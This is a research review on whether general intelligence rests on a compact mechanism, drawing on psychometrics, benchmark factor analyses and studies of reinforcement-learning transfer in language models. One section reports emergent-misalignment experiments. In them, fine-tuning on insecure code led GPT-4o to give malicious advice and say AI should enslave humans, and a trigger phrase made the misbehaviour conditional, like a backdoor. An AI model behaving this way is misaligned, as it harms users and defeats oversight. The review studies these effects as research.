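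I think that makes joint development the most plausible of the three, though it is the hardest to test. Key describes several cases in which a tool may have depended on a bodily change that the same kind of tool had encouraged, which makes cause and effect difficult to separate. Joint development is also compatible with either view of the mechanism, because culture could have favoured improvements to one general way of reasoning or a long series of separate aids to learning.

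Researchers could help to separate the possibilities by following children for years in societies that teach very different things, and giving them physical problems that none of those societies has taught them to solve. If culture supplies the general ability, the children's progress should depend heavily on what adults have taught them. If a general mechanism matures by itself, they should improve at similar ages everywhere. It would be hard to find problems that culture doesn't help with, however, because words and numbers help with almost everything.

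Breeding experiments would avoid this difficulty. Researchers have selected guppies for brain size, and they could similarly select a fast-breeding animal only for how well it learns from others, then test its descendants alone on unfamiliar problems. If solitary problem-solving improved too, the two abilities would probably share a mechanism. If it didn't, social learning could have evolved separately. Researchers could check the result by selecting for solitary problem-solving and then testing social learning.

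For our own ancestors, the best evidence would be the order in which genetic and cultural changes happened. If genetic changes affecting the brain came in a burst before tools became complex, a general mechanism probably came first. If they mostly came afterwards, culture probably came first. Repeated alternation between the two would suggest that they developed together. Archaeologists can date many of the tools, but Key notes that they lack the Stone Age DNA needed to date the genetic changes.

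## What correlated scores across tasks show

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Yudkowsky gave this pattern as one of his reasons for disagreeing with Hanson. As Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explained it. The pattern could mean that one mechanism produces all these abilities.

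### What factor analysis does

A correlation of 1 between two tests means scores on one rise exactly in step with scores on the other, while 0 means they don't tend to rise or fall together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation across a wide range of human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

Factor analysis is a way to explain a table of correlations with a few hidden quantities. The simplest version has only one, *g*, and each test's loading measures how closely its scores follow *g*. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. Suppose tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles and memory have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic should correlate at 0.72, and puzzles and memory at 0.42. The product of these two correlations must also equal the product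 of the correlations for vocabulary with puzzles (0.63) and arithmetic with memory (0.48). Spearman took this kind of regularity as the sign of a general factor.

A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between people. If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, that total captures (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k* of the variation, which is 55% for ten tests that correlate at 0.5. Saying that one factor explains 55% of the variation is therefore little more than another way of reporting the average correlation. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

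### Thomson's dice

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson replied to Spearman with dice. Throw a handful of them and add up the score, then leave half of them lying, throw the rest again and add up all the dice for a second score. Over many repetitions, the two scores correlate at 0.5, because half the dice count towards both. In general:

correlation = dice in common ÷ √(dice in first score × dice in second score)

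In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used 145 dice to imitate ten mental tests. 109 of the dice counted towards one test each, and the rest counted towards two to five each. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys. The scores passed Spearman's criterion for a general factor, although no die counted towards more than half of the tests. Thomson calculated that it would take more than 1,000 boys to tell his arrangement from one with a real general factor. He added that general ability might still exist.

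Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, but his later work left them to chance. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out the calculation. Suppose the mind contains *N* independent small abilities. One test draws at random on a share *p*₁ of them and another on a share *p*₂, so they have about *p*₁*p*₂*N* in common. Then, on average:

correlation = *p*₁*p*₂*N* ÷ √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

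If two tests each use a share *p* of the abilities, they correlate at *p*. With 1,000 small abilities and tests that each use 500, any two tests have about 250 in common, so they correlate at about 0.5 (250 ÷ 500). That is about the correlation found in people, yet only about one of the 1,000 abilities would contribute to all the tests in a set of ten. If the shares differ, the correlation is √(*p*₁*p*₂), which equals √*p*₁ × √*p*₂, so the correlations also have Spearman's product form. *Measuring mental capacity* fits a modern version of Thomson's model to test scores and reports that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

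The many-innovations view therefore also predicts a general factor, at least on long tests. In the earlier illustration, each task needed five of 1,000 equally useful innovations, so scores on two single tasks would correlate at only about 0.005. But 100 such tasks together use about 39% of the innovations, so scores on two 100-task tests would correlate at about 0.39. The correlation would be higher still if a few innovations were used much more often than the rest.

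Tredoux objects that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without, since a small ability that can help with any test is already a piece of it. This is a fair objection to Thomson's claim that chance alone produces the correlations. But it doesn't help the compact-mechanism view, because a general ability made of 1,000 independent pieces is not a compact algorithm. Tredoux also objects that something has to coordinate the pieces when the steps of a hard problem depend on one another. This second objection is more useful to the compact-mechanism view.

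*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three facts that random overlap doesn't explain well. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should use only a small share of the pool. Second, repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly. Third, brain damage sometimes removes one specific ability, whereas losing part of a common pool should weaken many. These facts are evidence against random draws from one pool, but weaker evidence against a stock of innovations in which some tasks have more in common than others.

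### Abilities that help each other

Van der Maas and colleagues offered a different explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others grow. For example, better short-term memory helps people learn good strategies, which in turn help them use their memory better. They compared the mind to a lake where the water, plants and animals may all do well because they support one another.

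In their simulation, each person had 16 abilities. Every ability had its own limit, and the limits were independent, so a high limit for memory said nothing about the limit for language. Each ability eventually settled at:

final level = own limit + 0.05 × (sum of the other 15 final levels)

With these numbers, raising one limit by 1 point raises that ability by about 1.14 points and each of the others by about 0.19. Adding these small effects between abilities raised the correlations among the abilities of 1,000 simulated people from almost zero to close to 0.5, and a single factor then fitted the scores well. Two simulated people could reach the same overall level, one through high limits on memory and the other through high limits on language.

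The researchers chose the value 0.05 rather than measuring it in children, so the simulation shows only that abilities could produce the pattern by strengthening one another. Including some negative effects between abilities made little difference to the result.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model but more specific about the overlapping parts. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) explain in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that a test question may require processes specific to words or to space, and also executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or suppressing an obvious wrong answer. Many different tests require executive processes, but no single process contributes to every question.

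In this theory, a strong spatial process can make up for a weak spatial one, but not for a weak executive one. Someone with a 90% chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of managing the executive part will solve it 45% of the time. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 50%. Weak executive processes therefore lower scores on many tests, which makes the scores correlate. If this is right, people have something like the concentrated stock of innovations described earlier, in which a few serve most tasks. Conway and colleagues concede that the theory doesn't yet specify which executive processes matter or how they are related.

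### One main dimension in AI models

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks (standard tests for AI) in place of mental tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed base models from 21 families. Ilić and Gignac used a public collection of test results, after removing thousands of near-duplicate models. Later analyses of other sets of models appear in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and in work by Krakauer.

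| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured by the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but all exceed the usual human figure. In a broader 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI found that the main dimension captured about half of the variation. In a separate comparison, it found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

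*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning instead of a single factor. But the comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two, so models that were better at comprehension also tended to be better at language modelling and reasoning.

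Part of the strength of the general factor comes from the choice of tests. None of Ilić and Gignac's tests measured spatial ability, and their three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so they were almost the same test. Ilić and Gignac add that models don't get tired or distracted, so their scores contain less of the random error that weakens correlations between human scores.

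### Size, data and common targets

Models differ enormously in how much computing power and data they were trained with, and more of both improves almost every ability. Suppose each test score has one part that depends on computing power and another that varies independently from test to test. If the first part has four times the variance of the second, any two tests will correlate at 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, but the correlation will be zero among models trained with the same computing power. Comparing models over a wide range of sizes or dates can therefore be enough to create a strong general factor. Epoch AI warns of this in its own data, where one benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025 and another covers only models released since December 2024.

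Real models fit this explanation fairly well. Ruan and colleagues found that computing power accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the main dimension within each model family. In Ilić and Gignac's much more mixed collection of models, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of weights.

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues shows that such a factor may reveal little about what a network contains. If larger networks learn more pieces from the same ordered list, the number of pieces learned describes each network completely. Scores on different tests would all rise with that number, even though a network that had reached the ten-thousandth piece would contain 10,000 separate pieces.

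Krakauer tried to remove the effect of progress over time by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. This reduced the main dimension's share from 90% to 77%. But release date is only a rough guide to computing power, because companies release large and small models at the same time. Size may therefore still explain much of what remains.

Developers also aim at the same targets, which can make their models' scores correlate across tasks. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on every task, with a "contingent" one, where developers must work on each ability separately and do so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI did find a weak second dimension in the scores, associated with strength at carrying out tasks on a computer and relative weakness at vision and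 advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, this is slight evidence for the contingent world.

Krakauer argues that models have been growing more specialised. On four of the tests, the main dimension captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among the four models released from September 2024 onwards. With so few models in the later group, the drop could easily be chance. Krakauer also reports that the correlations left after removing the main dimension average −0.24, and takes this as a sign of specialisation hidden by the general factor. But removing a dimension that weights five tests about equally makes the remaining parts of the scores nearly cancel out across the tests, so their correlations would average about −0.25 even if only noise remained.

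### What a general factor can support

A general factor is useful for prediction. A person's scores on a few tests help predict performance at school and at work. Ruan and colleagues used simple benchmarks and weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one index, which lets it compare models released years apart.

The factor is also evidence against the hypothesis that each ability depends on its own module and that nothing affecting one module affects the others. It does little to distinguish a compact algorithm from a common pool of innovations, mutual help or differences in training, because all of these predict that scores will rise together.

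A general factor describes differences between people or models, so, like the genetic studies discussed earlier, it can't reveal a mechanism that they all share and that works equally well in all of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) notes that psychology has long studied general mechanisms and individual differences as separate fields. A factor found among models also may not describe how models differ from people, since some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, as *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out.

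Intervening on a single system, as in the damage tests described earlier, can provide the missing evidence. The system's size, training data and developer stay the same, so they can't explain the result. Thomson's model predicts that if each ability used a random half of a common pool, disabling everything that arithmetic used would remove about half of what each other ability relied on. Disabling a random tenth of the pool would weaken every ability by roughly a tenth.

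Mutual help would be harder to detect this way, because it happens while abilities are growing, and a finished network's weights no longer change. Researchers have to intervene during training instead, by teaching a network one skill and testing it on others.

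## Transfer in large language models trained on narrow tasks

Transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. Researchers can measure it by training a copy of a language model on a narrow task and comparing the copy with the original. Many groups began doing this in 2025. Before that, arguments about breadth in language models relied heavily on GPT-3, whose training was broad.

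### Two verdicts on GPT-3

Yudkowsky judged in 2021 that GPT-3 generalised more widely than Hanson would have expected, and that it ran on memorised shallow patterns, which made it very unlike the way natural selection built humans. If he was right on both points, GPT-3 had broad abilities without a compact general algorithm. Its training was too broad to make it a clean counterexample to the compact-mechanism view, but Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of that view, accepts it as one case where breadth came from a large stock of patterns.

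Hanson's side can cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2023 that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes. That sounds like Hanson's account of innovation. Others reply that the basic design is one simple idea and that most of the gain came from using more computing power. This dispute is about how people build models, so it isn't evidence about what gradient descent produces inside them.

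The shallow-patterns verdict fits later models badly. They have proved long-standing conjectures and worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, which is hard to do with patterns that reach little beyond their examples. Yudkowsky also suspected that adding layers alone would not lead to AGI, because training had not taken GPT-3 through deep enough problem-solving. That is still untested because, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies also used RL to train models to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. Experiments on smaller open models can separate the effects of pretraining from those of RL.

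### Mathematics from tic-tac-toe

Reinforcement learning (RL) on a few checkable tasks is the closest current match to the situation described in the argument for a compact algorithm. Training rewards success on those tasks, and researchers test whether the model improves on others. But RL usually starts from a base model already trained to predict an enormous amount of text, so some of the competence the model shows after RL may have been present before.

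In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on text versions of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simple three-card form of poker) and a trading game. One model played both sides and was rewarded only for the final result of each game. Training lasted 400 steps of 128 samples each. The researchers then gave the models eight tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

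| Average score on the eight tests | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on poker alone raised the smallest model's score from 34.0 to 43.4. The researchers attribute the transfer to habits useful in both games and mathematics. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, according to another language model that classified them. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. On the many-innovations view, these habits would be separate innovations, and working through cases would be the more widely useful one.

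Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to make valid moves at all. The base Qwen3-4B model won 0.2% of games against a fixed opponent in Pig, a dice game that depends heavily on luck. After training only on tic-tac-toe, it won 97.6%. Tic-tac-toe teaches nothing about dice that could explain such a jump, so the base model was probably failing to make valid moves. The instruction-tuned version also won 97.6%, without any of this training. Similarly, base models often lose marks on tests because they don't give answers in the expected form.

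The gains also depended on the starting model. Llama gained only 2 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained 1.4. Performance collapsed when the model trained against an opponent that moved at random, so rewarding it for playing was not enough to produce the gains.

### Which kinds of training carry over

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open models that other groups had trained to reason. Models that improved at mathematics through RL generally improved at other tasks too. Models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

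Because those models differed in many other ways, the researchers also ran a controlled test. They trained two copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, while the other was trained with RL that rewarded correct final answers.

| Average score | Base model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
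| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

RL's transfer to other reasoning was real but uneven. About two thirds of the gain came from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Imitation raised that score further, to 68.6. The low starting score suggests that the base model often failed to answer in a usable form. RL's other gains were 15 points in graduate-level science, 11 in programming and less than 3 on questions from healthcare exams.

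RL may also transfer better partly because it changes the base model less. On one word problem, Huan and colleagues found that 15 words or word fragments in the RL copy's answer had changed rank among the likely choices relative to the base model, compared with 390 in the imitation copy's answer. The imitation copy had also picked up habits that don't suit every task. When asked to write a resignation email, it repeatedly second-guessed its own answer.

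### Did the base model have the ability already?

A model may be able to solve a problem but rarely do so. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶).

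RL-trained models did better than base models with one attempt, but base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its RL-trained counterpart by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce and eliminates some rare solutions. Imitating a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

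Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common source of test problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. The researchers checked the reasoning behind rare successes by hand and found at least one sound solution for most of the problems. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of checks by luck.

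RL might not enable a model to solve new problems, because the model may produce no correct answers to learn from. A common method, GRPO, has the model answer a problem several times, then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If every answer is wrong, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. With eight answers and a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each, all eight are wrong 99.2% of the time.

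*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) revises the earlier finding. Across five models, ordinary RL lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. In each of three rounds, the researchers then chose 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of each model's ability, showed the model a teacher's solutions, and continued with RL. This raised the share by 9.8 percentage points compared with the original models. RL can therefore build on a new idea once the model has it, but in this experiment the new ideas came from a teacher.

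*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposing view, that RL creates new abilities by making simpler steps more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is about 0.02%. If RL raises its reliability to 90% per step, its chance of solving the problem in a single attempt is 12%, even though it has learned no new step. This fits the earlier finding that models trained on number puzzles with three or four numbers could then solve ones with five or six.

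Whether RL "adds ability" depends partly on what counts as an ability. On both accounts, though, the base model already has most of the component skills, which matters more for the argument about compact algorithms. Those skills came from broad training on text, so the finished model's breadth is poor evidence about what narrow training can produce.

### When random rewards help

If narrow training mainly brings out abilities a model already has, even a poor reward might improve its performance. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4.

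The effect depended strongly on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with these meaningless rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than all the models' training data, correct rewards worked clearly better, and the other rewards changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the training method limits each update. If a word's probability can rise by at most a fifth in one step, a word at 10% can rise only to 12%, but a word at 90% never meets the limit because it can't go above 100%. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, and the limit holds back only the unlikely ones, so the model drifts towards what it already tended to do. Qwen tended to write code while solving problems, even though it couldn't run it. The share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%, and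 answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

But if the accuracy of answers with and without code had stayed the same, writing code every time would have raised the score only to 60.9%. Random rewards raised it to 70.8%, so nearly half of the gain must have come from something other than writing code more often.

Memorisation is one possible explanation for Qwen's improvement on maths benchmarks after training with meaningless rewards. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement on freshly generated calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that meaningless rewards shift Qwen towards retrieving memorised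 answers.

But *Checking the Checkers* also describes work in which researchers found gains on models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the update limit's effect is too small to explain them. One of the studies in this dispute, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), finds that training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. The review treats the question as open.

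*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests what a model can already do by applying the same reinforcement learning, with correct or random rewards, to versions saved at different points in its training. Early versions barely improved with either kind of reward. Later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly with random ones, and some runs from even later versions reached high accuracy with random rewards too. Success with random rewards therefore seems to show that a model already had the ability and that reinforcement learning only led the model to use it. A high score after narrow training is weak evidence of a newly learned mechanism unless a copy trained with random rewards does clearly worse.

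### How little has to change

The share of a model's weights that RL changes is another clue to what RL adds. Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL changed only 5% to 30% of the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is still at least 350 million changes. Rounding may also hide more changes, because weights stored with few digits can't record very small adjustments.

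Far fewer changes can be enough. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) kept the original weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fixed and used RL to train just 13 numbers. The method adjusts each layer along the directions in which it changes its input most strongly. Each adjustment combines fixed random patterns, and the trained numbers set how much of each pattern to use. Many layers share the same numbers, and all 13 take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

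On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model then scored about 91%. Its score before training was 76% in one set-up and 88.2% in another, so the gain could be about 15 points or only about 3. The average over six mathematics tests gives a steadier comparison. It was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% when RL could change all 7.6 billion weights, so training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the full gain.

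Imitation did much worse with updates of this size. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution makes the model learn many irrelevant details, whereas a reward carries little information, nearly all of it about success. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for example towards longer answers. They tested only mathematics.

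In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Constantin Venhoff and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that go with particular kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. Without changing a base model's weights, they added these patterns to its activity at moments chosen with the help of a model trained to reason. This closed up to 91% of the performance gap between the two models on the math benchmarks GSM8K and MATH-500, while steering only 12% of the words and word fragments.

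In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the RL-trained version's next word wherever the two models' top-ranked words differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%.

The hybrid also changes how we should read the results of Yue and colleagues. RL had evidently taught useful choices, even though the RL model did no better than the base model after 256 attempts. Each had solved about 61% of the problems, while the hybrid had solved 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be chance, but its lead over the RL model probably isn't. The RL model's answers had become less varied, which hid the value of the choices it had learned.

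### A control procedure or a switch

These results can be explained in two ways. The base model may contain a compact procedure for managing its own reasoning, which breaks problems into parts, detects problems along the way and switches to another approach. RL would strengthen this procedure, so practice at poker would help with algebra. Alternatively, RL may make a small change that leads the model to write longer answers, finish them and put them in the right form. This would give the model more chance to use the many skills it already has.

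Some evidence fits the switch explanation very well. RL-trained versions of Qwen3-4B nearly always began their responses with "Alright", and Zhang and colleagues found that forcing the base model to begin with that word alone recovered 35% of RL's gain. The success of random rewards on Qwen also fits this explanation.

But a simple switch doesn't explain the rest of the gain. The RL model also wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model, usually before checking something, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Making the base model stick more closely to its own most likely answers didn't help on these problems either. The hybrid's solutions averaged about 6,200 words and word fragments, so borrowing at 4% of positions meant roughly 250 borrowed choices per solution. In the successful solutions that the researchers examined, three quarters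 of these were ordinary changes of wording. RL had changed what the model did in particular situations, and no rule the researchers tried reproduced those changes.

The update's 13 numbers total 208 bits, too few for RL to have tuned a thousand skills separately, since each would get only about a fifth of a bit. The numbers must have acted on something that many solutions have in common. This is evidence for a shared control, at least within mathematics, but a shared control need not be an algorithm, because it can affect many skills without containing the procedure for any of them.

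A small update also does not mean that the control itself is small, as the edit that makes a chess program play to lose showed. A 26-byte update could adjust a compact procedure or a sprawling collection of habits for checking and planning. So far, the evidence supports a general, context-dependent control that already existed in the base model, but it does not show how complicated that control is.

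### Narrow training that changes conduct

The effects of training can also spread in ways nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples of code that had hidden security flaws and no discussion of ethics. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions the researchers chose, while the original model never did.

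The model's general behavior stayed normal when the user in the training examples gave a harmless reason for requesting insecure code, that it was for a computer security class. So something like bad intent seems to have spread, rather than the habit of writing unsafe code.

A model trained on examples of bad code could learn to write bad code or to behave badly in general. Both solutions would fit the training examples, which gives a rare chance to compare a narrow solution with a general one. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied a similar case in which models learned to give harmful medical advice. Ordinary training produced general misconduct. To limit the misconduct to medical questions, the researchers had to penalize changes in the models' answers on other subjects. The general solution also fitted the training examples better for an update of the same size, and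 it was more robust to random disturbance.

The result supports one part of the compact-mechanism view, that a search may find a general solution more easily than a narrow one even when the generality brings no benefit. Yudkowsky makes the same point in his remark about red and blue cars. But the general solution was easy to find here because of what the model had already learned. It had presumably learned to represent malice as one thing from text by and about malicious people, so a small change could increase malice everywhere. In Ebtekar and colleagues' terms, general misconduct was more accessible to this network than narrow misconduct, whatever the description length of general misconduct from scratch.

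Models can also learn the narrow solution when the training data require it. Betley and colleagues trained some models to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, and those models misbehaved broadly only when the phrase was present.

More importantly, these experiments show changes in conduct, not competence. A model that starts giving malicious advice hasn't learned any chemistry or law, but is using abilities it already had for a different purpose. The experiments show that one shared setting can govern behaviour across many subjects, but not that one algorithm supplies the ability to deal with those subjects.

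### Parts that unlike tasks share

Researchers can also look directly for components that a model uses across tasks. Eric Todd and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They gave it prompts with a few examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, translating it or naming a country's capital. Much of the information about which task to perform passed through the same few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. The researchers averaged what 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads produced for one task and added the result to the model's activity on a prompt with no examples. The model often performed the task anyway.

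The tasks shared the attention heads that carried the instruction, but the instruction itself differed from task to task, and the model still had to have learned the opposites and the capitals. On either reading of RL, we would expect roughly this kind of small, shared system for calling up separate skills.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness, and separate ones to produce the right language. Some of the parts it used for addition were also active when it worked out the year of a journal from its volume number. So the model reuses parts across tasks that look different. But the paper reports that its method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts tried,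 and these could well be the simpler ones.

Sharing is also far from complete. In the arithmetic studies described earlier, nearly half of the important units mattered for only one operation. If subtraction and multiplication use partly separate mechanisms, a single procedure for all reasoning seems unlikely, although a shared procedure could still direct the specialised parts. None of these experiments included the more direct test of removing a suspected general mechanism and then measuring a wide range of different abilities.

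### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, thinks engineers should try to isolate models' general abilities. He suspects that today's models rely too heavily on what they have memorized from the internet. In 2025 he proposed a "cognitive core", a small model that would keep the methods of thinking and problem-solving without most of the factual knowledge, and would look up facts when it needed them. He has suggested that about a billion weights might eventually be enough.

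There is some evidence that knowledge and reasoning can be separated in a language model. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a way to remove the parts of a model's weights that mainly stored memorised passages. The edited model could no longer recite most of those passages but did about as well as before on several tests of logical reasoning. However, it got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. Arithmetic seems to depend on method rather than memory, so the boundary between knowledge and reasoning is not where Karpathy's proposal would put it.

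The untrained Qwen models that Liu, Yu and colleagues tested provide weaker evidence. The model with 8 billion weights averaged about 5 points higher than the one with 4 billion on the six mathematics tests, and about 8 points higher on the two broader tests. Extra size may help more with knowledge than with method, but two models are too few to establish this, and the broader tests used a different kind of prompt.

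It may also be hard to reason well about a subject while looking up every fact. A doctor who hears a list of symptoms has to know which diseases to consider before looking anything up, and that knowledge is partly fact and partly method. If most fields are like this, removing the facts would also remove much of the skill.

Even a successful core could consist of a very large number of separate methods rather than a compact general algorithm. A billion weights at two bytes each come to 16 billion bits, enough to store 80 million innovations of 200 bits each. Such a core would show that general competence needs far less stored knowledge than the largest models have.
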